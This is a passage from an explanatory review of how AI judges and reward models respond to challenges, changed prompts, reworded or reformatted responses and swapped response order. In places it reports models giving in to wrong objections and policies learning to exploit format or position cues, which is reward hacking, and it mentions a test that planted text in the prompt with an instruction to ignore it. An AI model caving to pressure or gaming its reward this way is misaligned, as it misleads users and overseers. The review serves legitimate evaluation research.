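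A concession is also weak evidence of how the model reached its new answer. On arithmetic questions, Huang and Zhang found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually recalculated when challenged and mostly ended up correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly gave in without visible calculation. It was more likely to abandon a correct answer when told a wrong one than to abandon a wrong answer when told the correct one.

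Developers might instead challenge a judge's verdict as a second check, and this is riskier than Kim and Khashabi's accuracy figures suggest. Their models started at about 50%, so half of the objections were right. If a judge is right 80% of the time and someone disputes every verdict, 80% of the objections are wrong. At the average rates for a full rebuttal, its accuracy would fall to 57%:

80% × (1 − 0.452) + 20% × 0.664 ≈ 57%

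It would fall to 66% with the side-by-side rates. These rates come from questions on which models disagreed, so the losses would probably be smaller on easier questions.

Tests on actual judges support this. *Jagged Judges* (2026) tested nine models on judging tasks such as safety and toxicity, using items likely to leave judges uncertain. Trivial changes to the prompt altered 2% to 9% of verdicts, while repeated scripted challenges altered 25% to 71%, mostly away from the correct label. In pairwise rating, Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, overturned 49% of verdicts by GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with challenges that always favoured the losing response. When they chose the favoured response independently of the verdict, 19.4% still flipped, but with no net movement towards the response the challenge favoured. The judges apparently reacted more to being challenged than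 to the case for either response.

Many judges give a single verdict that nobody disputes, which avoids this problem. Removing ownership labels from their prompts is easy, but it won't make a model a reliable judge of its own answers. GPT-4o left about two-thirds of its errors uncorrected even without labels, so a judge that doesn't share the policy's mistakes would probably help more.

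## Reward model scores when the prompt around a text changes

The experiments so far used chat models, which can follow written instructions about what to judge. A standard reward model takes no such instructions, so the prompt in the user's turn is the only place to specify what a good response would be.

In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez changed the prompt around the scored texts without changing the texts. On one set of short moral examples, a 70-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy rose from 39% to almost 100%.

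### The same text after a question and after an instruction

Ghazaryan and Dönmez turned existing question sets into pairs of texts and counted how often a reward model gave the better text the higher score. Guessing would be right half the time. Two of the sets come from a collection called ETHICS. In the commonsense set, one text describes a morally acceptable action and the other an unacceptable one. In the utilitarianism set, the better text describes the situation that is more pleasant for the person in it.

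In the main experiment, the user's turn contained the same question for every item, and the item itself was in the assistant's turn. A follow-up replaced the question with an instruction that the item could plausibly be answering. These are the two prompts for the commonsense set, with a made-up item:

| Template | User's turn | Assistant's turn |
|---|---|---|
| Constant question | "Is the following action morally acceptable." | "I found a wallet on the bus and gave it to the driver." |
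| Matching instruction | "Describe, in the first person, an action that is morally acceptable." | "I found a wallet on the bus and gave it to the driver." |

The other text in this pair might be "I found a wallet on the bus and kept the cash." Neither text makes much sense as a reply to the question, because the user asks about an action without describing one, and the chatbot then describes an action without saying whether it is acceptable. As a reply to the instruction, the text about giving the wallet to the driver is correct and the one about keeping the cash is wrong.

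For utilitarianism, the question was "Is the following situation pleasant for the person?" and the instruction asked for a situation that a person would find pleasant. All five reward models did better with the instructions:

| Reward model | Utilitarianism, question → instruction | Commonsense, question → instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-8B | 49.7% → 69.8% | 56.8% → 97.6% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 58.5% → 73.1% | 54.0% → 95.9% |
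| INF-ORM-70B | 41.7% → 69.3% | 39.4% → 99.6% |
| InternLM2-7B | 54.4% → 76.8% | 89.3% → 97.3% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 50.6% → 78.7% | 67.5% → 97.4% |

The commonsense figures come from 954 pairs of nearly identical texts. The main experiment had a second flaw, because about half of its commonsense pairs consisted of unrelated texts. With the pairs fixed and the question unchanged, INF-ORM-70B's accuracy fell from 48% to 39%.

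INF-ORM-70B's accuracy rose by 60 percentage points, so it must have reversed its order on at least 60% of the pairs. Both ranking invariance and score invariance therefore failed.

Oddly, INF-ORM-70B was right well under 50% of the time with the question. Perhaps people mostly ask whether something is acceptable when it is dubious, so a dubious action seems more natural after the question. That is only a guess, and InternLM2-7B was right 89% of the time with the same prompt.

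Reward models can still judge pairs correctly when the question is always the same. The justice set in ETHICS has the same layout, with the question "Is the following statement reasonable to say?", and the five models were right on 84% to 91% of its pairs. This is probably because an unreasonable statement looks like worse writing whatever comes before it, while a clear sentence about keeping the cash does not.

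An instruction also doesn't help when the model can't tell acceptable texts from unacceptable ones. The commonsense set includes long Reddit posts, which Ghazaryan and Dönmez scored separately because the posts don't come in matched pairs. A random acceptable post outscored a random unacceptable one 55% to 63% of the time with the question, and 58% to 66% with the instruction. On the harder half of the data, the instruction made almost no difference for these posts.

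### Stereotypes, pronouns and the noise floor

Ghazaryan and Dönmez made a smaller change to two tests of social bias. StereoSet gives a short context, such as "My professor is a Hispanic man", and several possible next sentences. One fits a stereotype ("He came here illegally"), one contradicts it ("He is a legal citizen") and one is irrelevant ("The knee was bruised"). They added "Continue the following text with one more sentence" before the context, which had been the whole prompt.

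Switching between the two prompts changed 13% to 23% of the choices between a stereotype and its opposite, depending on the reward model. But wherever a model had a clear leaning on gender, profession or race, it leaned the same way with both prompts.

InternLM2-7B's scores changed most. With the bare context, it scored the irrelevant sentence above the stereotypical one in 56% of pairs, and Ghazaryan and Dönmez concluded that it sacrifices relevance to avoid stereotypes. With the instruction to continue the text, it did so in only 13% of pairs, much like the other four models. It also scored the anti-stereotypical sentence above the stereotypical one less often, in 45% of pairs instead of 59%. The trade-off therefore seems to depend on leaving out the instruction. A similar pattern across 16 reward models has the same weakness, since only five models were tested with the instruction.

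The other test, WinoGender, compares versions of a sentence that differ mainly in a pronoun, such as "The technician told the customer that he could pay with cash" and the same sentence with "she". Adding "Complete the following sentence" changed between 9% and 32% of the decisions.

When Ghazaryan and Dönmez scored identical inputs again with a different batch size (the number of texts a computer processes at once), some decisions changed. Batch size can affect how the computer rounds numbers, and a tiny difference is enough to reverse a near-tie.

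| Test | Decisions changed by the instruction | Decisions changed by the batch size |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet (stereotype or opposite) | 13% to 23% | 0.2% to 4.3% |
| WinoGender | 9% to 32% | 2% to 20% |

On StereoSet, the smallest effect of the instruction is three times the largest effect of the batch size. On WinoGender, the ranges of the two effects overlap. For InternLM2-7B, ArmoRM-8B and Eurus-RM-7B, changing the pronoun makes about as much difference as numerical noise, so part of the instruction's apparent effect on these models may be noise.

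The share of changed decisions can also overstate the effect on training. When two texts have nearly equal scores, reversing their order flips the hard label, but if the score is used as the reward, both texts still get almost the same reward.

### Bias or a changed task

The best defence of the reward models is that they were trained to score how well a response serves a prompt, and a new prompt can call for a different response. *Poolwise* supports this with two of the same models, Skywork-8B and ArmoRM-8B, whose scores depended far more on what the prompt asked for than on how it was worded. Rewording a prompt while asking for the same thing moved their scores by about 0.2 standard deviations on average. Replacing the prompt with a random other one lowered the scores by about 3.6 standard deviations, and replacing it with one on a related subject that asked for something else lowered them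 by 1.9 to 2.6.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied ten reward models, again including these two. They scored every token in each model's vocabulary as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The scores distinguished more finely between positive words than between negative ones. A negatively worded prompt reversed this pattern, and the researchers compare the reversal to framing effects in people.

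A rater that scores answers could reasonably behave this way, because fine distinctions matter most among plausible answers. One small model scored "pathologist" at −9.3, about the same as "killers". The similar scores are weak evidence of how the model rates pathologists, since neither word is a sensible answer to the question.

This defence also limits what the high commonsense scores mean. INF-ORM-70B's 99.6% shows that it can distinguish acceptable actions from unacceptable ones and give higher scores to the kind the user requested. It doesn't show that the model scores acceptable actions higher in general. An obvious control, which Ghazaryan and Dönmez did not run, would be to ask for an unacceptable action. A model that then scored keeping the cash higher would be rewarding compliance, while one that still scored returning the wallet higher would have something closer to a moral preference.

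Their Moral Stories test comes closer, because its prompt describes a situation and an intention without asking for moral behaviour. In one story, Jerry wants to brush his teeth but can't find his toothbrush. He either buys a new one or uses his partner's. The five models scored the action that follows the social norm higher in 88% to 95% of the stories. But each text also includes the action's consequence. When Jerry buys a toothbrush, a coworker compliments him, and when he uses his partner's, his partner throws him out. A reward model could therefore do well on this test just by giving higher scores to happy endings.

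A change in task doesn't justify every shift in scores. The instruction "Complete the following sentence" is no reason to favour a different pronoun, yet Skywork-8B scored the female version above the male one in 27% of pairs without the instruction and 39% with it. Skywork-8B is not among the three models with the most numerical noise, so the increase looks more like a real effect of the prompt than noise.

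The differences between the two templates in *Libra* are also hard to explain as a change of task, because the right answers are the same for both. One model's average accuracy was 68.0% with one template and 56.1% with the other, which means it gave more wrong labels with the second. Another model's accuracy hardly changed (88.2% and 87.5%).

There is also evidence that reward model scores sometimes depend little on the prompt. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) found that removing the question from a worked solution generally changed the scores less than removing parts of the solution did. A worked solution often repeats most of the problem, and a missing question doesn't contradict anything, unlike the wrong prompts in *Poolwise*. Removing context had a larger effect in ordinary conversations. When *Poolwise* kept only the user's last message, the final response's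 score moved by 0.6 to 1.1 standard deviations on average across 17 reward models and judges. A last message such as "make it shorter" is hard to interpret without the earlier ones.

For commonsense and utilitarianism, the better explanation seems to be that the instruction changed the task, since none of the texts was a correct reply to the original question. Still, anyone who took the scores without the instruction as a measure of moral preference would have concluded that INF-ORM-70B had the worst moral judgment of the five models and InternLM2-7B the best. INF-ORM-70B had the highest score of the five on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. With the instruction, INF-ORM-70B came first and InternLM2-7B fourth. Ghazaryan and Dönmez warn against treating score differences on these two sets as differences in ethical judgment.

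This mistake is less likely in ordinary RLHF, because the policy's responses are replies to the prompts that appear with them. It is more likely when a developer uses a reward model to filter stories, documents or other texts that weren't written as replies. The developer then has to invent a prompt, which partly determines which texts pass the filter.

Subtracting each prompt's average score would not fix this, since it leaves the order of texts under that prompt unchanged. It can also remove useful information. *Poolwise* tested a version of this correction on a pool of responses to many prompts, using separate responses to estimate each prompt's average, and kept the top-scoring 30%. People had rated the responses' helpfulness from 0 to 4. For all six reward models, the average rating of the selected responses was 0.07 to 0.33 points lower with the correction than without it. Some prompts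 had better responses than others, and the uncorrected scores partly reflected that.

### With and without a chat template

Nobody seems to have compared a text reward model's scores with its full chat template and with no template. The closest test is in *Poolwise*, which removed single markers from the template. Removing the end marker had a large effect on other models besides the Skywork model described earlier. Five of the six main reward models have an end marker. Without it, the margin between a response's score with its own prompt and its score with a random one shrank by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations in four of them. In the fifth, the margin was much smaller to begin with and fell by about half. Removing the start marker changed the margin by at most 0.12.

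In robotics, adding a template did the damage. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, used video-language models to measure a robot's progress. The model gets the video up to some moment, a statement that the robot completes a given task, and the unfinished line "The answer is:". The reward is

r = log P("True" | video so far, statement)

The reward should rise as the robot gets closer to finishing, so Chen and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the rewards and the order of the moments in the video, where 1 means the reward always rises and 0 means it has no relation to time. They then wrapped the same query in a chat template.

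| Robot dataset | Qwen3-VL-8B, without → with template | Molmo2-8B, without → with template |
|---|---|---|
| Two-armed YAM robot | 0.947 → 0.269 | 0.570 → 0.408 |
| Franka robot | 0.943 → 0.528 | 0.696 → 0.615 |
| One-armed YAM robot | 0.946 → 0.703 | 0.691 → 0.546 |
| Average | 0.945 → 0.500 | 0.652 → 0.523 |

The request was the same in both conditions, so a changed task doesn't explain the drop. But the result is only suggestive for reward models that score text. These video models weren't trained as reward models, and their reward is the probability that the next word is "True". That word is an obvious continuation of "The answer is:". A chat template typically opens a new assistant turn, where the model might report success with "Yes" or a full sentence instead. A trained reward model computes its score with an extra layer, so the score doesn't depend on the probability of a particular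 next word. The test also ordered moments within one video, which is quite different from choosing between two responses.

The problem may lie in how researchers get answers from language models in general. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tested six language models, without any rewards, on 200 maths questions each, with the same worked example in the prompt. Adding the chat template lowered accuracy for all six, usually by a lot.

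Removing part of a template harmed text reward models, while adding one harmed the robot reward, probably because each score works best in the format it was designed for. The text reward models learned to produce their scores at the end of a templated chat, whereas Chen and colleagues wrote their query as plain text for the model to continue.

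## Reward model rankings when responses are quoted, respaced or reworded

Ghazaryan and Dönmez changed only the prompt around each text, whereas Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, mostly changed the text itself. They added quotation marks or spaces, swapped answer formats or reworded everything, then checked whether reward models still scored the better response higher. Quotation marks and spaces made little difference to accuracy, but rewording lowered it by 10 points or more for most of the models.

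### A test of rankings

Every item in RewardBench has a prompt, a better response and a worse one. Wu and colleagues applied 28 kinds of change to these items and tested ten models that ranked near the top of RewardBench in December 2024. Seven of the models score each response separately, and the other three are language models that compare two responses.

Wu and colleagues tested mainly whether the ranking of responses stayed the same, because requiring identical scores would be too strict. A response between two rows of quotation marks is arguably worse written than a plain one, so a lower score can be fair. But if both responses get the same quotation marks, their scores should drop by about the same amount and their ranking should not change.

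Their main measure is the fall in accuracy, where accuracy is the share of pairs in which the better response scores higher. This is a little looser than ranking invariance, because reversals in opposite directions cancel out. If accuracy is 92% before and after a change, up to 16% of the pairs may still have changed order, 8% from right to wrong and 8% from wrong to right. A large fall does prove that many rankings reversed.

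### Quotation marks, spaces and new wording

One change puts ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and of each response. Another puts a space on both sides of every punctuation mark. In a third, Llama-3-70B paraphrases the prompt and both responses. The table shows how much each change raised or lowered accuracy, in percentage points, for seven of the ten models. The last column covers only maths items, where Wu and colleagues swapped the answer formats of the two responses.

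| Reward model | Quotation marks | Extra spaces | Rewording | Answer formats exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-3B | 0 | −1 | −14 | −13 |
| Skywork-8B v0.2 | +1 | −1 | −16 | −23 |
| URM-8B | −1 | −1 | −11 | −8 |
| QRM-8B | +4 | −1 | −10 | −2 |
| InternLM2-20B | −2 | −1 | −8 | +1 |
| Skywork-27B v0.2 | −2 | −2 | −15 | −19 |
| Skywork-Critic-70B (pairwise) | 0 | −1 | −10 | −15 |

Quotation marks had their largest effect on QRM-8B, raising its accuracy from 71% to 74% (a gain of 4 points before rounding), so they must have reversed at least 4% of its rankings. They changed the accuracy of the other three models by less than a point.

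These quotation marks change the punctuation but do not attribute the text to a speaker, so the response is still the chatbot's reply to the user's request. None of the 28 changes resembles the speaker prompt in *DialDefer*, so the small effect of the marks is not evidence that reward models would ignore a phrase like "Marta said".

Rewording disrupted the rankings much more, but some of the disruption may come from errors in the paraphrases. Wu and colleagues checked only a small number of them by hand. One of their prompts asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. The better response is "Dolphin and shark", and the other is worse only because it names three kinds of animal instead of two. An automatic paraphrase could easily blur such a small difference.

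That excuse doesn't apply to another of their changes, which replaces letters with identical-looking ones from other alphabets. A person wouldn't notice, but the reward model gets different tokens, and Skywork-8B v0.2's accuracy fell by 32 points. Quotation marks and spaces may do so little harm because they leave the words' tokens mostly intact.

### Changes that favour one response

In the maths items of RewardBench, every correct solution puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, and every incorrect one puts it after the heading "# Answer". A reward model could therefore rank the solutions by format alone. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the accuracy of Skywork-8B v0.2 fell from just above 95% to 73%.

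A model that relied only on format would have dropped to zero accuracy, so this one was mostly responding to something else. Its accuracy without a format cue is probably between the two figures, because the swap moves the cue to the wrong answer rather than removing it. InternLM2-20B stayed at about 95%, which suggests that it didn't rely on the cue. Format is part of an answer's styling, so a policy can learn to produce whichever format scores higher.

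Comments added to code also lowered GRM-3B's accuracy much more when they differed between the correct and incorrect programs. When Wu and colleagues added "# bad" after every line of both programs, GRM-3B's accuracy fell by 6 points. When they added "# bad" to the correct program and "# good" to the incorrect one, it fell from 96% to 10%. Identical comments hurt Skywork-27B v0.2 more than GRM-3B, lowering its accuracy by 20 points when both programs had "# bad" comments.

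In one test, Wu and colleagues copied the better response into the user's message, in quotation marks before the real request, and added an instruction to ignore it. They did not change the two responses in the assistant's turn. URM-8B's accuracy fell from 87% to 44%, worse than guessing, while Skywork-8B v0.2's fell only from 91% to 82%.

These reward models moved away from an answer that appeared in the prompt, whereas the models in Hu and Qu's experiment moved towards it. That may be partly reasonable, because a user who says to ignore a text probably doesn't want it as the reply. As with the moral scenarios, the new prompt may have changed what counts as a good response.

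### Scores that move while rankings hold

Wu and colleagues also plotted the raw scores before and after each change. Some changes with little effect on accuracy still shifted the scores drastically, although they don't give a single number for the size of these shifts.

The size of the shift would be hard to interpret anyway. To compare models, the researchers converted scores to a scale from 0 to 1 with the logistic function. Raising a raw score from 0 to 2 moves the converted score from 0.50 to 0.88, but raising it from 4 to 6 moves the converted score only from 0.982 to 0.998. Reward models trained on pairs have no fixed zero, so the same raw shift can look large for one model and negligible for another.

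Wu and colleagues warn that such shifts could make reinforcement learning unstable. The danger is greater when only some responses have the feature that causes the shifts, because then the shifts don't cancel out. This could happen if a policy starts to put some of its replies in quotation marks.

### A penalty for scoring a paraphrase differently

As a remedy, Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. They took a dataset of responses with human ratings and had Llama-3-70B paraphrase each response. With s for the human rating and ỹ for the paraphrase of y, training minimises the average of

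(r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

The first term pulls the score towards the human rating. The second is the penalty, and its strength, α, was 10 in the main experiments. If people rated a response 3, and the reward model gives it 3.5 and its paraphrase 2.5, the first term is 0.25 and the second is 10, so training mostly reduces the gap between the two scores. The formula still needs the human rating because a model could bring the penalty to zero by giving every response the same score.

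Wu and colleagues also tested a simpler method: adding the paraphrases as extra training examples with the same ratings as the originals. The table shows accuracy on the original items, then on the changed ones, with the drop in brackets.

| RewardBench category | Standard training | Paraphrases as extra examples | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% (15.3) | 93.0% → 80.8% (12.2) | 90.5% → 82.6% (7.9) |
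| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 54.1% (16.6) | 67.5% → 54.6% (12.9) | 66.4% → 57.7% (8.7) |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% (9.2) | 79.8% → 72.6% (7.2) | 78.9% → 73.1% (5.8) |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% (20.7) | 85.2% → 67.0% (18.2) | 84.9% → 69.1% (15.8) |

The penalty roughly halved the drop in accuracy on both chat categories, but partly because the model did worse on the original items. On Chat, 4.3 points of the reduction come from higher accuracy on the changed items and 3.1 from lower accuracy on the originals. On Chat Hard, lower accuracy on the originals accounts for slightly more than half of the reduction. On Safety, the model with the penalty is less accurate on both kinds of item, so its smaller drop is not an improvement. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because the training data contained no explicit safety examples.

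The penalty also helped with changes that the model had not trained on. On Chat Hard, the loss from all changes other than paraphrasing fell from 17.1 to 8.9 points. Oddly, the loss from paraphrasing barely fell, from 6.6 to 6.4. Responses in this category differ subtly, so some paraphrases may have removed the difference, which training for steady scores cannot restore.

Wu and colleagues then used the steadier reward model and the standard one to improve a chatbot's output. In one test, a language model wrote 64 responses to each prompt and the reward model picked the best. In another, they fine-tuned the language model on such picks. Llama-3-70B compared the final responses that each procedure produced with the two reward models, and preferred those from the steadier one in up to 59% of cases.

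AI judges tend to favour longer responses, so the comparison was repeated on pairs whose lengths differed by no more than three tokens. The steadier model won 58% and 57% of the comparisons when it picked responses directly, but only 52% after fine-tuning. Each check used only 100 to 250 pairs, so the 52% could easily be due to chance. The evidence is therefore weakest for fine-tuning, the result that concerns training labels and matters most for a trained policy. The comparison with the standard reward model also doesn't show whether the penalty works better than adding the paraphrases to the data.

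### Newer reward models

In *Reward Auditor*, Zang and colleagues tested 26 models, some of them newer than those in *reWordBench*, with ten changes of their own, five to the prompt only and five to the responses only. On chat items, quotation marks around the prompt significantly lowered confidence in the better response for 2 of the 26 models, and spaces around punctuation did so for 3. Rewording the responses had this effect on 20 models, and translating them had it on 22. The models were much steadier on maths and code.

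The 26 models include three successive versions of one Skywork reward model, all built on Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives effect sizes, which are the average drop in confidence divided by the standard deviation of the drops. A positive number means confidence fell, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant fall.

| Change | First version | v0.2 | V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks around the prompt | −0.05 | −0.10 | 0.07 |
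| Spaces around punctuation in the prompt | 0.21* | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Responses reworded | 0.38* | 0.44* | 0.45* |
| Responses translated | 0.46* | 0.44* | 0.55* |
| Responses restructured in Markdown | 0.23* | 0.26* | −0.49 |

The newest version's confidence no longer drops when the responses are in Markdown, but the model is no steadier than the first version when someone rewords or translates them. Rewording is still a problem for this family, although quotation marks never had much effect. On this evidence, newer reward models aren't generally steadier.

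Some of these losses may be justified, because two of the rewrites that Zang and colleagues print as examples add or remove an error, and a good reward model should react to both changes. In one, the original response correctly works out that if a month starts on a Monday, the 23rd is a Tuesday, but the lengthened version concludes that it is a Wednesday. In the example of rewording, the original calls flæskesteg, a Danish pork dish, a "roast beef dish", and the new version drops the mistake.

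The two benchmarks can also give different results for the same model. Skywork-27B v0.2 had no significant loss of confidence under any of the ten changes in *Reward Auditor*, yet rewording lowered its accuracy by 15 points in *reWordBench*. The tests use different items, and *reWordBench* rewords the prompt as well as the responses. *Reward Auditor* also measures confidence rather than accuracy. In that paper, Zang and colleagues compared their confidence measure with the shift in accuracy and found rank correlations from −0.50 to 0.67, depending on the type of change and the subject.

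Zang and colleagues tested whether a reward model's risk score or its change in accuracy better predicts the results of training. They took five reward models with low risk scores and five with high ones. With each, they trained one policy under normal conditions and another with altered prompts and encouragement to write in altered styles. GPT-5 then judged which of the two policies gave better answers. The higher a reward model's risk score, the worse its second policy did compared with its first, with a rank correlation of −0.88. For the change in accuracy, the correlation was −0.26, which was not significant.

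This is some of the better evidence that a loss of confidence matters even when rankings stay the same. But the ten reward models came from the two ends of the scale, which tends to inflate a correlation. The altered conditions also combined many changes, most of which had larger effects than quotation marks, so the result provides little evidence about quotation marks in particular.

Two newer studies suggest that reward models are more robust to rewording. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models respect an individual user's preferences, used a language model to reword every response and found that the reward models' preferences persisted. In this benchmark, the better response follows specific requirements that the worse one violates, and a paraphrase is less likely to obscure such a difference.

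*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found that rewording a robot's task often changed how general-purpose models judged the same attempt. Two models trained to give rewards were much more consistent. Larger size alone did not ensure consistency, and some models that were accurate on average still changed their verdicts when the wording changed.

### Training on the differences that matter

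Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, proposed another way to make reward models steadier. They point out that a paraphrase can accidentally change a response's quality, as the flæskesteg example shows. Their method, Crome, relies mainly on teaching the reward model which differences should count.

First, a language model names qualities that make a response good, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites responses to be better or worse in one of them. Each rewrite and its original form a training pair with a clear winner. Srivastava and colleagues then take pairs of responses, replace the question with an unrelated one, and label each pair a tie. For a tie, the training loss is

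−½ · [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)], where d = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

This loss is lowest when the two scores are equal, so the reward model learns not to give higher scores for length or neat formatting when neither response answers the question. In principle, this training also suits Ghazaryan and Dönmez's main experiment, where the texts came after a question they didn't answer.

Wu and colleagues had not released their data, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark with 23 of the changes. This means the new accuracies are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. As a pairwise rater, Gemma-2-9B reached 60.0% accuracy on the changed items with ordinary training, 64.7% with an earlier method called RRM, and 72.7% with Crome.

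Most of Crome's lead over RRM on the changed items was already there on the original ones, where Crome was 5.3 points more accurate. The lead grew to 8.0 points on the changed items. By the team's measure of relative loss, which uses a different average, Crome lost 19.8% of its accuracy and RRM lost 21.5%. For the version that scores responses one at a time, the loss was about 16 points with Crome and 18 with either of the other methods.

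Srivastava and colleagues also tried other kinds of ties, including ties between a response and its paraphrase, which is close to the idea behind Wu and colleagues' penalty. The steadiest version on the rebuilt benchmark instead used ties between the better response and a language model's rewrite of the worse one, which matched the better response's content but kept the worse one's style.

Crome avoids the main drawback of the penalty, since its average accuracy on the original benchmark went up. However, its training set is about three and a half times as large, and a language model wrote most of it. When reward models picked the best of 32 responses, GPT-4 preferred Crome's pick in 45% of cases and the ordinary reward model's in 22%, with ties in the rest. Crome was also more accurate on unchanged items, so that result can't be attributed entirely to steadier rankings.

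## Order of responses, and scoring them alone or in pairs

In pairwise rating, the order of the two responses can change the label even when their wording stays the same. Scoring each response alone avoids this, but the scores often contradict the judge's own comparisons, and the order of the options on the scoring scale can affect the scores.

### Swapping two summaries

Lee and colleagues measured position bias in judges they used to make training labels. Three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 chose between two summaries, then chose again with their order swapped. A judge that chooses based on content picks the same summary both times, even though its position has changed.

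| Judge | Chose the same position both times | Position favoured in those cases |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L (largest) | 18% | First, in 94% |
| PaLM 2 S | 21% | Second, in 91% |
| PaLM 2 XS (smallest) | 56% | Second, in 99% |

A judge that tossed a coin would also pick the same position in both orders half the time, but it would pick the first and the second equally often. PaLM 2 XS nearly always picked the second, so it wasn't just guessing. Researchers therefore need two measures, which the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls position consistency (how often the verdict stays the same when the responses are swapped) and preference fairness (how far the judge favours one position over the other).

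The first response doesn't always have the advantage. The largest PaLM 2 model favored the opposite position from the two smaller ones. The strength of the bias also varies. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a study of only 29 questions, the first response won most of the verdicts on 72% of the questions with GPT-4o-mini and 59% with GPT-4.1-mini, though the second figure is not significantly different from 50%. When judges ranked five responses at once in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), the response in each position was ranked top between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, close to the 20% expected without bias.

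### What averaging removes and what it leaves

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, give a simple model that explains why Lee and colleagues' averaging needs both orders. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that response A wins divided by the probability that B wins. In slightly simplified notation:

log-odds for A when A comes first = v + b

log-odds for A when A comes second = v − b

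Here v is how strongly the judge favours A regardless of order, and b is the bonus for coming first. The average of the two lines is v, and half their difference is b. With only one order, we can't tell a preference for A from a preference for the first position.

Suppose v is 1 and b is 2.

| | A first | A second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds for A | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Probability that A wins | 95% | 27% | 61% |

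Without the position bonus, the judge would prefer A with log-odds of 1, or a probability of 73%. Averaging the log-odds recovers this figure exactly, while averaging the probabilities, as Lee and colleagues did, gives 61%. In this model the averaged probability always favours the same response as v, so a constant position bonus can weaken a soft label but can't reverse it.

However, v includes everything the judge likes about A, deserved or not. Suppose B is more accurate, so v should be −1, but A is more detailed and the judge overvalues detail by 2. Then v is again −1 + 2 = 1. Both orders give the same numbers as before, and the averaged label still favours A at 61%, which is now wrong. Swapping gives each response the position bonus once, but A benefits from its extra detail in both orders.

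Averaging over both orders also leaves some position bias if the bonus for coming first depends on the response. If A gains 3 from coming first and B gains only 1, A keeps an undeserved advantage of 1, which is half the difference between the two bonuses.

In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found a bias that remained after they had ChatGPT score each pair in both orders and averaged the scores. ChatGPT tended to give higher scores to detailed and stylish responses, even when correctness should have determined the label. The resulting labels matched human ones for 78% of pairs on open questions, but only 56% on maths and 48% on multiple-choice questions.

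After training on these labels, the policy won more comparisons judged by human evaluators, but the share of its responses that satisfied them fell by 4.6 percentage points. Li and colleagues then had the judge check final answers against a reference answer first, which raised its accuracy to 80% on maths and 82% on multiple-choice questions. Satisfaction rose to 2.1 points above its level before training. The label accuracies are firmer evidence than these changes in satisfaction, which amount to about 11 and 5 responses on a test of 240 prompts. The improved version also had extra training on harmful prompts.

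Labels averaged over both orders can still be useful when the judge has a strong position bias. Lee and colleagues trained one policy on labels from PaLM 2 XS and another on labels from PaLM 2 L. People preferred the first policy's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time, and the second's 71% of the time. After a correction for length, both figures were 59%. They didn't train a policy on labels from a single order, so the results don't show how much averaging helped.

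### Random order and consistent verdicts

Running every pair twice takes twice as much compute. An alternative is to run each pair once in a random order. In the example, about half of such pairs would get a label of 95% for A and the rest would get 27%, which again averages 61% over many pairs. Position then adds random errors to individual labels but doesn't favour either response overall.

A fixed order is riskier if position predicts the reward. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), models trained this way on maths questions learned to favour options based on their position, and several also chose option A more often in other subjects. Moving a harmful answer to another position, with its text unchanged, changed how often one biased model chose it by roughly 84 percentage points. These models were answering questions,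 but a judge could learn the same bias if the better response usually comes first in its training pairs.

For this reason, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) shuffled the responses while training their judge in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. In their system, Rubric-ARM, one model writes a list of criteria for each prompt and another compares two responses against the list. They tested it and four other judges with the responses in the test's original order, in reverse order and in random order. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy on PPE-IFEval, which tests whether judges can tell which response follows the instructions, and the average gap between lowest and highest on six tests.

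| Judge | Accuracy on PPE-IFEval, lowest to highest | Average gap, six tests |
|---|---|---|
| RRM-7B | 29.6% to 75.8% | 22.1 points |
| RM-R1-7B (DeepSeek) | 51.0% to 54.7% | 6.2 points |
| RM-R1-7B (Qwen) | 50.4% to 55.2% | 4.6 points |
| Rubric-RM | 67.0% to 70.8% | 2.5 points |
| Rubric-ARM | 70.8% to 71.8% | 1.3 points |

RRM-7B reasons at length before it chooses, but on this test it apparently chose mostly by position. A judge that chose only by position would get each pair right in one order and wrong in the other, so its accuracies in the two orders would add up to 100%, and RRM-7B's add up to 105%. In random order it scored 51%, so the 75.8% is very weak evidence of its ability to judge.

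Rubric-ARM was the steadiest, but it is unclear how much the shuffling contributed. Rubric-RM, an earlier system that learned only by imitating examples, was already almost as steady, and no version of Rubric-ARM was trained in a fixed order for comparison. *Writing-Zero* (2025) offers some evidence that training can reduce the bias. Its pairwise reward model at first favoured the later response, but its choices moved towards an even split between the two positions during reinforcement learning. An even split doesn't prove consistency, because a judge can favour the first position on some pairs and the second on others.

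When Rubric-ARM supplies the reward for a policy, it compares each new response with a reference response in both orders:

reward = ½ × (1 if it wins when shown first) + ½ × (1 if it wins when shown second)

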